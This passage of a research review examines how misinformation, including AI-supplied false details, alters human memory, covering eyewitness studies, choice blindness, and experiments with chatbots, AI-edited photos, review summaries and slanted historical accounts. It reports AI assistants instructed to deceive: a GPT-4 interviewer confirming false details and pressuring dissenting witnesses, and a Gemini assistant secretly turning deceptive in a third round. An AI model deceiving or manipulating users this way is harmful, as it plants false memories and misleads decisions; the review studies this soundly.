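The hints were a short list of the differences found in the first experiment, such as that suggested descriptions tend to be longer and contain more hedges. In the fourth experiment, they helped judges catch more suggested descriptions without raising more false alarms, so the judges became more sensitive, not just more suspicious. However, the hints came from the same descriptions that the judges were classifying. The fifth experiment avoided this problem by using descriptions of the stop sign. Judges without hints did no better than chance (the slightly negative d' is probably noise), and judges with hints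 got about 55% right. The stop sign descriptions were also much shorter, so they gave judges less evidence.

Even the best of these results would be of little use for judging an individual witness. Only 21 of the 89 descriptions in the fourth experiment were suggested, so a judge who called every description real would have been right 76% of the time. Judges with hints were right about 62% of the time overall. At the rates in the table, when they called a description suggested, they were right about 33% of the time, compared with 29% for judges without hints.

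The task was hard partly because the judges only read accounts from people who had said yes. Anyone who had recognised the suggestion and rejected it gave no description. Schooler and colleagues point out that judges might do better if they could see and hear the witness.

### Altered memory, compliance or guessing

A person who says "yes, I saw it" may not remember seeing it. They may never have noticed the original detail and be guessing, or they may remember reading about the sign and trust the questionnaire. Or the suggestion may have damaged the original memory. Loftus and Hoffman (1989) describe a witness called Mike who wrongly recalls a screwdriver. They call this last explanation the "impairment" view and note that researchers first took such errors as evidence for it.

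McCloskey and Zaragoza challenged that view in 1985 by leaving the suggested item out of the test. Someone who had seen a hammer and then read about a screwdriver had to choose between a hammer and a wrench. If the suggestion had erased the hammer, misled people should have done worse than people who weren't misled, but they did about as well. This is good evidence against wholesale erasure, but it can't show whether anyone believed they had seen the screwdriver, because the screwdriver wasn't an option.

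A suggestion can succeed without erasing anything if the person's memory is only partial. According to fuzzy-trace theory, which Brassil and colleagues summarise, people store both the exact details of an event and its gist. A witness who remembers only the gist, that the thief had some kind of tool, has no reason to object when a later account calls it a screwdriver.

Another possibility is that people remember the suggested item but forget where they came across it. Lindsay and Johnson tested this in 1989 by asking some participants whether they had seen an item, yes or no, and asking others to choose among possible sources, including the misleading text. *And That's the Way It Was?* (Nuest, 1993) reports that offering the source options eliminated the misinformation effect. Asking about the source seems to make people look for evidence of where an item came from instead of answering from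 familiarity alone. Nuest objects that the misleading text came straight after the event, whereas real witnesses may testify years later. A question about the source would not help witnesses who had forgotten it by then.

Zaragoza and Lane (1994) tested more directly whether people believe they saw suggested items. In five experiments, they asked people where they remembered each item from, so that anyone who remembered an item only from the later material could say so. Some misled people still claimed to remember seeing the suggested items. The size of the effect varied, and misleading questions produced more of these errors than a misleading narrative did, perhaps because people have to recall the scene to answer a question.

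These experiments suggest that compliance and guessing explain some but not all of the misinformation effect. They also suggest that it is risky to ask users only whether an AI's claim matches what they remember, because a user who says yes may be remembering the AI's version. Asking where they first came across the claim would sometimes reveal this.

### When people receive an altered version of their own answer

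Choice blindness experiments give people false information about their own choices. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports the first of these experiments, in which 120 people saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and were asked to choose the more attractive face in each pair. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

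People noticed 13% of the swaps at once. The total was no more than 26% even when the researchers counted everything people reported afterwards, including pictures they picked out only after learning about the trick. Whether the two faces looked alike made no difference. Of the people who noticed none of the swaps, 84% believed they would notice if someone did this to them.

The explanations for swapped choices were as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real ones. Some people cited a feature that only the rejected face had. Schooler's misled students described less of what they had seen, which was a slight clue that the memory had been suggested. Johansson's participants, however, were holding the wrong photograph and could describe it in full. Someone reading an AI's edit of their own text is in a similar position, because the altered version is on the screen and the original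 may not be.

These figures measure what people notice when they have no reason to be suspicious. Johansson and colleagues expected that most people would spot the swaps immediately if asked to look for them. Later measurements of pupil size suggest that people may also notice a swap without mentioning it. In Vogel, Hall and colleagues' *The right face at the wrong place* (2024), people made the opposite mistake, rejecting outcomes they had wanted, with very high confidence, because they had reached them through an incorrect action. A study that includes only swapped outcomes would not detect these false alarms.

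People may have only weak preferences between strangers' faces, so it matters whether they also accept changes to their account of an event. Scientific American's *Picture this* connects this to police misconduct, since an officer could alter a witness's statement and show it to the witness again. Cochran and colleagues tested this online in *Memory blindness* (2016). In the first experiment, 186 people watched a slideshow and answered questions about it, then saw their answers again with some of them changed. Their later answers shifted on the altered items but not on the others. In the second experiment, people picked a suspect from a line-up. Among those who did not detect that the researchers had changed their choice, 54% later picked someone different, and 57% of these changes matched the alteration, which is about 31% of everyone who had missed it.

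Stille and colleagues argue that the first experiment measured detection too loosely to show whether alterations affect only people who miss them. Their own study, with the kidnapping film and the hidden stickers, distinguished people who missed an alteration from those who noticed it. 72% of people accepted at least one altered answer, and people were more likely to correct larger alterations.

At the end, everyone answered new questions about the film. When people had accepted an altered answer, 68% of their new answers moved towards the alteration. Only 19% of unaltered answers changed in any direction. Answers also changed much less often when people had corrected the alteration.

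The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of accepting a false answer. People are more likely to accept an alteration when they remember the detail poorly, and they are also more likely to change such an answer anyway. Participants who accepted a false answer had also just defended it aloud and may have wanted to stay consistent. The final questions came immediately afterwards, so the study can't show how long any change lasted.

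Even when people corrected an altered answer, they may not have fully restored the original. When they moved an altered mark back along the scale, 64% of the new marks were closer to the false answer than the original mark was, and 19% were further from it. The average error was small, about 8 millimetres on a 96-millimetre scale. Some of the shift toward the false answer may be an artefact, because a person who had first marked the very end of the scale could only miss in one direction.

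People's acceptance of altered records varies widely. Stille and colleagues describe a field study in which 41% of people accepted a switched photograph of someone they had recently spoken to, but in later experiments with filmed crimes, 6% or less accepted the altered record. In another team's study, people accepted only 10% of the changes made to their answers about their own past misbehaviour. They presumably knew that subject far better than they would know a film, but they may also have been suspicious because the experimenter had left the room with the questionnaire for ten minutes. An AI that misreports something users know well about their own lives may therefore be easier to catch than one that alters their notes on a meeting.

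### Repetition, delay and warnings

Repeating false information makes it more influential. O'Donnell, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase*, combined 19 effects from 12 studies, most of which compared one exposure with two or three. On average, repetition lowered accuracy by 0.38 standard deviations (Hedges' g, 95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.59). This moderate effect might be larger outside the laboratory, where people can encounter the same false claim many times over several weeks.

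Repetitions from several people were no more misleading than repetitions from one. In one of O'Donnell and colleagues' experiments, participants watched video interviews with either a single witness or three women who looked and sounded different. They answered 58% of questions about the misleading details correctly with one witness and 57% with three, compared with about 72% for details that no witness had misreported. Across eight comparisons, the effect of adding sources was −0.01. Three independent witnesses are normally better evidence than one who repeats herself, but participants did not seem to consider this. O'Donnell and colleagues think participants judged claims by how easily the claims came to mind. If so, a chatbot that repeats an error in several answers could be as persuasive as several separate sources.

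Misinformation also made confidence a poorer guide to accuracy. Participants in the same experiment chose between two answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Their accuracy on the misleading details stayed near 50% at every level of confidence except the highest, while on the other details it rose steadily with confidence.

According to the research that Stille and colleagues review, the misinformation effect is larger when a long time passes between the event and the false information, and when the memory test comes soon after the false information. The usual explanation is that people resist misinformation when they notice that it conflicts with their memory, which is harder once the memory has faded. Someone who reads an AI's minutes on the day of a meeting should therefore be better at spotting errors than someone who reads them a month later.

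People also resist false details better when they have reason to distrust the source. In an early experiment that Stille and colleagues describe, people who had seen slides of a car accident were less influenced by false details attributed to the guilty driver or his lawyer than by those attributed to a bystander. Explicit warnings also work, according to Brassil and colleagues, whether people receive them with the misinformation or at the memory test. In Blank and Launay's 2014 meta-analysis, warnings given after exposure cut the misinformation effect to less than half its usual size. Such warnings can work only if people still have some memory of the event or of where the false detail came from.

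Telling people which memory is false works even better. Nautilus' *What Makes a Memory Real?* (2024) describes a study in which Ciara Greene and her colleagues led 52% of participants to believe that they had got lost in a shopping mall as a child. Two to four weeks later, the researchers told them that the event was invented, and three days after that only 8% still believed in it. Some may have kept the belief but not wanted to contradict the researchers. The researchers could also identify the false memory because they had planted it, whereas a general warning leaves people to work out which of their memories are wrong.

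## Experiments in which an AI supplies false details or images

In newer versions of the misinformation experiment, an AI replaces the misleading questioner. The best-known come from one group at the MIT Media Lab, working with Elizabeth Loftus, a pioneer of research on false memories. The group has studied a chatbot that interviews witnesses, a chatbot that discusses a news article, and AI-edited photographs. In all three experiments, people reported more false details after the AI had supplied them. It is much less clear whether people noticed that the details were false, because the researchers don't seem to have asked.

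### A robbery and an AI police interviewer

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent security-camera film of an armed robbery in a shop. A control group of 50 then took a memory test without being questioned first. The other 150 answered 25 yes-or-no questions before the test, five of which presupposed something the film did not show. One question was about a security camera at the spot "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot.

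These 150 people formed three equal groups. One group answered the questions on an online form. Another received the same questions from a scripted chatbot, introduced as an AI police interviewer. The third talked to a chatbot running on GPT-4, which also commented on their answers. If someone went along with a false detail, the chatbot said the detail fitted the evidence and often elaborated on it. If someone disagreed, it could reply that most people had answered differently.

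A few minutes later, everyone rated whether they had seen various things in the film, from 1 ("definitely no") to 7 ("definitely yes"). These included the five false details, and a rating above 4 for any of those counted as a false memory. All but six people repeated the test a week later.

| Group | False details accepted the same day | False details accepted a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control, no questioning | 10.8% | 20.4% |
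| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These figures are shares of the five false details, not of people. Participants who talked to the generative chatbot accepted an average of 1.8 of the five, compared with 0.5 in the control group.

The scripted chatbot did not mislead people significantly more than the form did, so the chat format and the police role made no clear difference by themselves. The generative chatbot's comments did make a difference. They repeated the false detail, added to it and pressured anyone who disagreed, and the experiment can't show which of these mattered most. The experiment also didn't test a human interviewer making the same comments. A person might have misled people just as much, since earlier research that Chan and colleagues cite found that confirming a witness's false answers strengthens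 false memories without any AI.

The false memories were still present a week later, but the chatbot's effect had shrunk. On the day of the experiment, people who had talked to the generative chatbot accepted about 26 percentage points more of the false details than the control group. A week later the gap was 16 points, because the control group's errors had nearly doubled. The first test may have caused some of this increase, since it asked the control group whether they had seen a car or a tattoo that nobody had mentioned to them before. After a week, the differences between the generative chatbot group and the groups that used the form or the scripted chatbot were no longer statistically significant.

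Chan and colleagues also report that confidence in false memories was about twice as high with the generative chatbot as in the control group (1.02 against 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 3). This difference partly reflects how many people had false memories, rather than how sure they were of them. The score is the rating minus 4, and a false memory needed a rating of at least 5, so every false memory scores at least 1. An average of 0.48 is therefore possible only if it includes zeros, presumably from people who had no false memories.

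The researchers list no question about whether participants noticed anything false in the interview, so the experiment measures susceptibility but not detection. The two should be kept separate because a person can notice a problem, at least for a moment, and still later report the false detail. In one conversation, the chatbot asked about "the robber with the tattoo", and the participant replied that they weren't sure there was a tattoo. The chatbot answered that this did not agree with its records, but that a tattoo would have been easy to miss. The participant later reported having seen one.

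Because the researchers saved the conversations, someone could count such objections, along with objections to questions that contained nothing false. But a lack of objections would be hard to interpret, because a yes-or-no question about a camera gives people no obvious way to object to the car. Someone who answers "no" may be rejecting the whole premise or may not remember a camera.

Being interviewed by a chatbot does not always damage a witness's memory. Dando and Adam (2025), *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, had a chatbot take witnesses' first accounts with brief, systematic questions, and those witnesses remembered more in a later interview with a person. What an interviewer says to a witness seems to affect memory more than whether the interviewer is an AI.

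### False claims slipped into a conversation

*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) studied people discussing the news with a chatbot, which is more common than giving a statement to a police chatbot. Each of the 180 participants read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the UK. After a short unrelated task, one group received no further information, two groups read either an honest or a misleading AI summary of the article, and two discussed the article with either an honest or a misleading chatbot. The misleading summary and the misleading chatbot both mixed false claims with true ones.

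Participants then said whether each of 15 points, ten real and five false, had appeared in the original article, or answered "unsure". People who had talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories and remembered the fewest real points of any group.

The evidence on summaries is weaker. According to the paper's abstract, the misleading summary also increased false memories, but Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, describes the increase as slight and not statistically significant. With 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Repetition may also explain some of the difference between conversations and summaries. A false claim may come up several times in a conversation but only once in a summary, and repetition alone makes false information more influential.

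The misleading chatbot left people less sure of their correct memories than people in the honest groups, and with the lowest confidence in their memories overall. Perhaps they sensed that the article and the conversation disagreed but couldn't tell where, or perhaps the conversation muddled their memory of the article. Asking whether the chatbot had said anything that conflicted with the article would have helped to separate these explanations, but Hedrih's account of the questionnaire mentions only measures of memory, confidence, familiarity with AI and distrust of official information. This study, too, is therefore evidence that people are susceptible to distortion, but it leaves open whether they can detect it.

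### Edited versions of photographs people had already seen

*Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) examined false details shown in images rather than described by a chatbot. In the experiment, 200 people looked through 24 photographs for two minutes, played Pac-Man for two minutes and then looked through a second set. For some of them, AI tools had changed 12 of the 24 pictures in the second set. The edits included adding a military vehicle, removing melting ice and changing a runner's ethnicity. Other participants saw five-second videos that an AI had generated from the original or edited pictures.

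Finally, everyone answered questions about the originals, with the relevant part of each picture masked. These are the results for the 12 pictures that had edited versions:

| Second set | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Confidence in wrong answers (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs again | 18.9% | 66.2% | 4.5 |
| Videos made from the originals | 23.7% | 58.2% | 4.4 |
| Edited photographs | 31.4% | 53.9% | 5.0 |
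| Videos made from edited photographs | 38.7% | 43.8% | 5.4 |

The remaining answers were "unsure", and their share barely differed between the groups. So the edits led people to give wrong answers instead of correct ones, without making them more hesitant. People who had seen videos of edited pictures were also more confident in their wrong answers than the control group was. Animating the edited pictures seemed to make matters worse. People who saw the animated versions gave significantly fewer correct answers than those who saw stills and were significantly more confident in their wrong ones, although the number of wrong answers did not differ significantly between these two groups.

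Participants had some reason to expect changes. They learned from the introduction that they would see a set of pictures and then "filtered" versions, and the second set was labelled AI-enhanced. Every group saw the label, so the experiment can't show whether it helped. Neither general scepticism towards media and institutions nor familiarity with AI filters significantly predicted who made fewer errors.

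The questionnaire again measured memory and confidence but not whether people had noticed the edits, though some probably had. A person might notice a military vehicle appear in the second picture and, a few minutes later, be unsure which version had come first. That person would be confusing two similar outside sources, and a wrong answer at the end would not prove that they had failed to detect the edit.

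With little extra work, the researchers could have measured detection by asking participants whether anything had changed in each picture in the second set. The 12 edited pictures would have given a detection rate and the 12 unedited ones a false-alarm rate, and the two rates together would have given d'.

### Results from other teams, and criticism

In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, the participants read an AI-generated police report on it that was either accurate or contained misinformation. The misinformation significantly impaired their memory of the incident and changed how they perceived it, especially if they identified strongly with the police. These effects were smaller when people actively looked for errors or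 watched body-camera footage. The study is not a direct replication of the MIT experiments, since people read a report instead of talking to a chatbot. But a different team found a similar effect with other material, and with a gap of a day instead of a few minutes between the event and the misinformation. This makes it less likely that the effect depends on peculiarities of the MIT group's methods or materials.

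In an experiment at University College Cork, nearly 440 people watched deepfaked film clips, and about half misremembered the film as a result, according to Popular Science's *Deepfake videos may be convincing enough to create false memories*.

In most of these experiments, the AI misleads people because the researchers told it to. *Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) instead examined what happens when people ask an AI for help. After watching a 36-second surveillance video of a robbery, 28 people wrote a witness statement with either ordinary GPT or a version that followed a standard police protocol for questioning witnesses. Some users of the ordinary version asked it for details they might have missed, though a model that hasn't seen an event can only guess at these. In that group, people who felt they understood the event clearly tended to trust what GPT wrote more.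 In the guided group, feeling clear about the event corresponded more closely to remembering it accurately. The study had few participants and nobody wrote without AI, so it can't show how much GPT changed anyone's memory, but it suggests that users can end up with false details by asking for ones they missed.

Critics of the wider field question whether people in such experiments have false memories at all. Both the witness-interview and photograph papers cite a 2023 replication of the shopping-mall experiment, which put the rate of false childhood memories at 35%. Neuroscience News' *False Memories Are Harder to Create Than Once Thought* reports that a re-analysis of the same data found no participant had formed a fully false memory, and that many had described real events or expressed serious doubts about the invented details.

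Convincing people that a childhood event happened is far more ambitious than convincing a witness that a robber had a tattoo, so the re-analysis does not refute the AI experiments. But it is a reason to check what they count as an error. In the witness study, a rating of 5 out of 7 was enough, and a person could give that rating because they assumed the police chatbot probably knew best. The tests also lacked an option such as "the chatbot mentioned this, but I didn't see it". In the older experiments without AI, letting people say where a detail came from sometimes eliminated the misinformation effect. Until someone runs the AI experiments with such an option, it will be unclear how many of these errors are false memories and how many are guesses or deference to the AI.

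### Forgetting which parts the AI wrote

A person who remembers that a claim came from an AI can decide to check it, but people who have worked with a chatbot often forget where a claim came from.

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, asked 184 people to come up with five ideas for solving each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then write a sentence about each idea. The participants used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, so they had its help with both steps for some items, one step for others, and neither for the rest. About a week later, they saw their 40 sentences among 20 unfamiliar ones and had to say whether they had used AI for the idea and for the sentence.

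People were best at identifying an idea's source when they had come up with the idea and written the sentence themselves. The odds of a correct answer were 95% lower than for unaided work when they wrote their own sentence about an idea from the AI chatbot, and 86% lower when the idea was theirs but the AI helped with the sentence. Accuracy was also lower when they used AI for both steps, though by less than these figures might suggest.

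A 95% fall in the odds of being correct means a smaller percentage fall in accuracy. If people correctly identified 90% of their unaided ideas, their odds of being correct would be 9 to 1. A 95% reduction would lower those odds to 0.45 to 1, or about 31% correct. With an 86% reduction, they would be correct about 56% of the time.

The source monitoring framework could explain this, since it holds that people treat remembered effort as a sign that an idea was their own. Someone who writes a sentence about the chatbot's idea also has to think about it, and a week later may take the memory of that thinking as evidence that the idea was theirs. A general habit of claiming authorship could produce a similar pattern, since a person who always answers "I did it alone" will be right about all their unaided work and wrong about the rest. But Zindulka and colleagues also analysed the answers with a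 computational model of source memory and reached the same conclusion, so this habit is unlikely to explain everything.

Participants were less confident about work that involved AI, so they had some sense of the difficulty. They still overestimated how well they could identify the source, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. If they later learned that the chatbot had been unreliable, many would not know which of their ideas to re-examine.

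Readers who took no part in writing a text may not register its source. In *Who—or What—Told You?*, a University of Mannheim study, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) asked 101 German speakers to imagine preparing for a pub quiz. The participants saw 84 trivia statements, each on a simplified screenshot of one of six websites. Three were sites that people associate with AI-written content, such as chatbots, and three were sites with human authors, such as online encyclopedias. Nobody told the participants to remember the websites. In a surprise test, they had to distinguish the old statements from 42 new ones and name the site where each old statement had appeared.

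The method infers what people remember from the errors they make. A reader who remembers that a statement came from an AI but forgets that it was ChatGPT will guess another AI site, not Wikipedia. If readers remember whether a source was an AI, their wrong answers should fall within the correct category more often than by chance.

To separate memory from guessing, the researchers fitted a model that works in steps. A person who recognises a statement remembers the exact site with probability c. If not, they remember whether it was an AI or a human site with probability d. If they remember neither, they guess the correct category with probability g. The chance that they name a site in the correct category is therefore:

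P = c + (1 − c)[d + (1 − d)g]

For AI sites, the estimates were 0.01 for c, 0.00 for d and 0.51 for g, which gives a P of 51%. People who recognised a statement from an AI site were therefore no better than chance at placing it in the right category. For human sites, c was 0.05, d was 0.12 and g was 0.49, so P was about 57%. Participants still remembered the statements themselves well.

Metzger and colleagues point out that participants hardly remembered the individual websites either and may have paid no attention to sources of any kind. The result therefore doesn't show that readers care about sources in general but ignore AI. Participants had little reason to notice sources, because the statements were trivia and the researchers had assigned them to websites at random. A reader looking up a drug dose might pay more attention to the source.

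Even when people know that an AI produced something, they may not be more sceptical of it. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) reports that 61.6% of people who read an AI-generated dialogue recognised that an AI was involved. They rated it about as credible as did people who thought that two humans had written it (4.11 against 4.18 on average). The 61.6% is hard to interpret because every dialogue came from an AI, so we don't know how often people would have mistaken a human dialogue for an AI's. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* describes two experiments with 1,223 people, in which a misleading article influenced readers' reasoning whether the researchers attributed it to a human or to an AI. However, other studies that Metzger and colleagues review found that people trust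 content less when they believe an AI produced it.

### Differences from ordinary use

Most of these experiments used material with no personal connection to the participants, such as a stranger's robbery or an article about Thai elections. People probably resist false details better when they know the subject, as they seemed to when researchers altered their answers about their own past misbehaviour. But people often consult an AI because they know little about a subject. Research on false claims about the user would be especially valuable for legal cases. *AI generated media and the erosion of trust in legal settings*, a review of such cases and of research on memory, found no study that directly examined whether AI-generated evidence can distort memory and elicit false confessions.

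Participants also faced no consequences for being wrong. Real witnesses, whose mistakes would be serious, might check their memories more carefully and reject more of the false details. But they might also defer more to a real police system than the online volunteers did to an imaginary one.

In the MIT experiments, participants used the AI in a single sitting. Someone who uses the same assistant every day could hear a false claim many times, and their original memory would have longer to fade, which could make the effect larger. But they could also learn from experience that the assistant makes mistakes. A single session can't show which of these matters more.

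The absence of a second source more predictably makes false details harder to detect. Participants could not replay the robbery or return to the article, and they had no competing account to consult. Hedrih notes that people outside the laboratory usually get information from several sources and can verify points that matter to them. The experiments therefore show how people do when they can rely only on memory. This is a fair test for witnesses, but it may understate how well people do when they can easily check the original document.

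Distortions were also far more common than one would expect from an ordinary assistant. A fifth of the questions in the witness study were misleading, and AI tools had altered half of the photographs in the edited sets. Participants therefore had several chances to become suspicious, more than someone who meets one false detail among hundreds of accurate ones.

The chatbots in the two MIT conversation studies ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which much more capable models have since replaced. The models' age matters less here than in a study of how often AI makes mistakes, because the researchers chose the false details and instructed the models to convey them. The results don't show how often a current assistant would mislead a witness without such instructions.

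## Experiments in which users could check the AI against the original

In the MIT experiments, people could check the AI's false details only against their memory. Having the original at hand should help, but only if people look at it. One experiment tests this directly by giving people an AI assistant and the original videos and letting them choose freely between them. In three other studies, an original existed, but most people who read the AI's version never saw it.

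### An assistant that turned deceptive in the third round

Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, asked 917 people in the US and UK to answer questions about short news and history videos. The three rounds covered the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. Each round had three questions and three videos, and each answer appeared in only one video. One question asked what the Louvre thieves had dropped (a diadem). Some participants had videos of less than a minute, and others had videos of one to five minutes. All participants typed their answers and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 5.

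A control group had only the videos. Everyone else also had a chat assistant, running on Gemini 3 Flash, that could process the videos. For some participants, its answers were meant to be accurate throughout. For others, they were meant to be accurate for two rounds, but in the third the assistant followed a hidden instruction to give false but plausible answers, refer to real moments in the videos and never hedge. About 90% of its answers in that round were wrong. Participants learned of the deception only at the end of the study.

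Møller and colleagues counted a segment as watched if the person had seen more than half of the part that contained the answer. These are the results for the longer videos, some of which come from adding or subtracting the differences in the paper:

| Condition | Correct answers, segment watched | Correct answers, segment not watched |
|---|---|---|
| Videos only | 86% | 50% |
| Accurate assistant | 93% | 85% |
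| Deceptive assistant (round 3) | 81% | 17% |

The shorter videos gave similar results. With the deceptive assistant, people who had not watched the segment were right only about 20% of the time. Among people who had watched it, accuracy was 9 percentage points lower with the deceptive assistant than in the control group, compared with 5 points lower for the longer videos.

The drops of 5 and 9 points probably understate the risk to someone who watches the video and also consults the assistant. About half of the answers in the "watched" group came from people who had not asked the assistant, so it could not have misled them. If they did as well as the control group, the drop among those who did ask was roughly twice as large. People also chose whether to watch. Those who watched despite having an assistant may have been more careful than average, so watching may protect other people less.

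Average confidence was near 4.5 out of 5 in all three conditions. It was slightly lower when people had not watched the segment, but having an assistant, whether accurate or deceptive, made almost no difference. Checking only the answers people felt unsure about would have caught few of the false ones.

### How many people opened the video

Møller and colleagues also recorded what people did before each answer. In the third round, the shares of answers were as follows:

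| What the person did | Short videos, accurate assistant | Short videos, deceptive assistant | Long videos, accurate assistant | Long videos, deceptive assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only asked the assistant | 42.3% | 39.7% | 58.8% | 51.3% |
| Asked, then watched the relevant segment | 7.9% | 15.7% | 9.9% | 13.8% |
| Asked, then opened a video but missed the segment | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.6% | 4.9% |
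| Watched the segment, then asked | 7.1% | 9.7% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Only watched the segment | 30.3% | 25.4% | 15.1% | 16.9% |
| Anything else | 11.2% | 7.3% | 10.2% | 7.3% |

People checked more often when the assistant was deceptive, so some of them probably suspected something. To estimate how well their suspicion tracked the deception, we can treat opening a video after asking the assistant as an alarm. With short videos, people who asked the assistant first went on to open a video 31% of the time when the assistant was deceptive and 18% when it was accurate. With long videos, the figures were 27% and 16%. In both cases d' is about 0.4, which is better than chance but poor.

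Even this may overstate how well people could sense a false answer without checking. Someone who caught one error would have good reason to check the next two answers, and the table includes those checks. But people may also have doubted some answers that they did not think were worth the effort of checking.

The time people took also suggests that some became suspicious. In the third round, the accurate assistant made people 15% faster than the control group on short videos and 37% faster on long ones. With the deceptive assistant, people were 1.5% slower than the control group on short videos and only 24% faster on long ones.

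The study doesn't show how many people noticed that the assistant had changed. The exit survey asked how informative and reliable its answers had been, how much people trusted chatbots and whether they would want AI help with similar tasks. It did not ask whether the answers had become worse or whether any had seemed false. The single reliability rating doesn't show whether someone noticed the change, because it covers two accurate rounds as well as the deceptive one. People could mention problems in an optional comment box, but the paper doesn't report how many did.

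People relied on the assistant more as the study went on. In the group with the accurate assistant, people only asked the assistant for 22% of answers in the first round and 42% in the third with short videos, and for 37% and 59% with long ones. In the control group, the share who watched the relevant segment barely changed, so tiredness is unlikely to explain the shift. People may have come to trust the assistant, or learned how convenient it was.

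If it was trust, much of that trust rested on answers people had not verified. They both consulted the assistant and watched the relevant segment for only 20 to 25% of questions in the first round and 17 to 20% in the second. For the rest, they had little evidence that the assistant was accurate except that its answers sounded right, and the later false answers sounded just as right.

Møller and colleagues attribute their results to the combination of early trust and later errors. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because no group had a deceptive assistant from the start. People given the false answers in the first round might have accepted nearly as many of them.

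### Summaries of product reviews

Someone with the original can notice a change of tone, though it is harder to pin down than a false answer about a diadem, which contradicts a particular moment in a video. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, report that AI summaries of product reviews and news interviews changed the sentiment of the original in 26.42% of cases, up from 21.86% in the earlier version of their paper. The rise comes entirely from adding two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 27B, which changed the sentiment of 27.8% and 26.5% of product reviews, respectively, and each changed the sentiment of more than 40% of interviews.

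Some of these changes may be labelling errors. Alessa and colleagues told their peer reviewers that the labelling model agreed with customers' star ratings for 92% of a sample of reviews. If it independently mislabelled 8% of originals and 8% of summaries, up to about 15% of pairs could have different labels even if no summary had changed anything. The true figure is probably lower, because a review that is hard to classify is likely to have a summary that is hard in the same way.

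The team recruited 70 people to test whether such changes affect decisions. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the team chose examples with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive. People said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading the summary and 52% after reading the original review. The university describes this as 32% more likely to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62%. People were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

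These results apply to only a small share of review summaries. In the earlier version of the paper, Alessa and colleagues found that about 4% of product review summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive. The experiment did not test whether the more common shift, from positive to neutral, makes people less likely to buy. It also did not include summaries written by people, so it can't show whether a human editor would have softened the reviews less.

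Participants saw either the review or the summary for each product, so they could not compare the two. In at least some cases, the difference would have been easy to spot. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* describes a review of a Samsung tablet that begins with praise, then complains about storage, connection problems and the battery, and ends with the customer returning the tablet. The summary presents these faults as minor drawbacks to weigh against the tablet's strengths. Anyone who read the whole review would see that the reviewer disagreed. Shopping sites usually show reviews on the same page as the summary, but people read the summary to avoid reading the reviews.

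### Accounts of historical events

An accurate account can also influence opinion. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), 1,912 Americans read short accounts of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and of student protests in 1968 for more representation of ethnic minorities. Some read text from Wikipedia, and others read accounts by GPT-4o, written either with its default framing or with a deliberately liberal or conservative one. All the AI accounts were factually accurate. Readers then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

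| Account | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The effect of the default account was small. A randomly chosen reader of that account would have a more liberal opinion than a randomly chosen Wikipedia reader about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the accounts made no difference. The effect was not statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), Karell said that the team would probably have found no effect for well-known events such as the September 11 attacks, about which people already have firm views.

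Each participant read only one version of each event. Outside the experiment, a reader could open the Wikipedia article, but checking individual facts would not reveal a problem, because the facts in the AI account were correct. The reader would have to compare what each version emphasised. Even then, a difference would not show which version was slanted, since Wikipedia's editors also choose what to include and how to describe it. The study shows that the accounts had different effects, but it is evidence that GPT-4o distorted the events only if we treat Wikipedia as the standard.

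The conservative account had a significant effect only on readers who were already conservative. Liberals and moderates may have noticed the slant, or their existing views may have made them harder to persuade. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it measured readers' opinions but not whether they noticed any slant. The liberal account moved all three groups by about the same amount, including conservatives, who had the most reason to object.

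### When the original is a person's own opinion

An AI that helps someone write can change readers' impression of what that person thinks, which readers usually can't look up as they could a historical event. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 UK adults each considered three political propositions. For each one, they rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the list or the participant's paragraph, and the participant edited it until it reflected their opinion.

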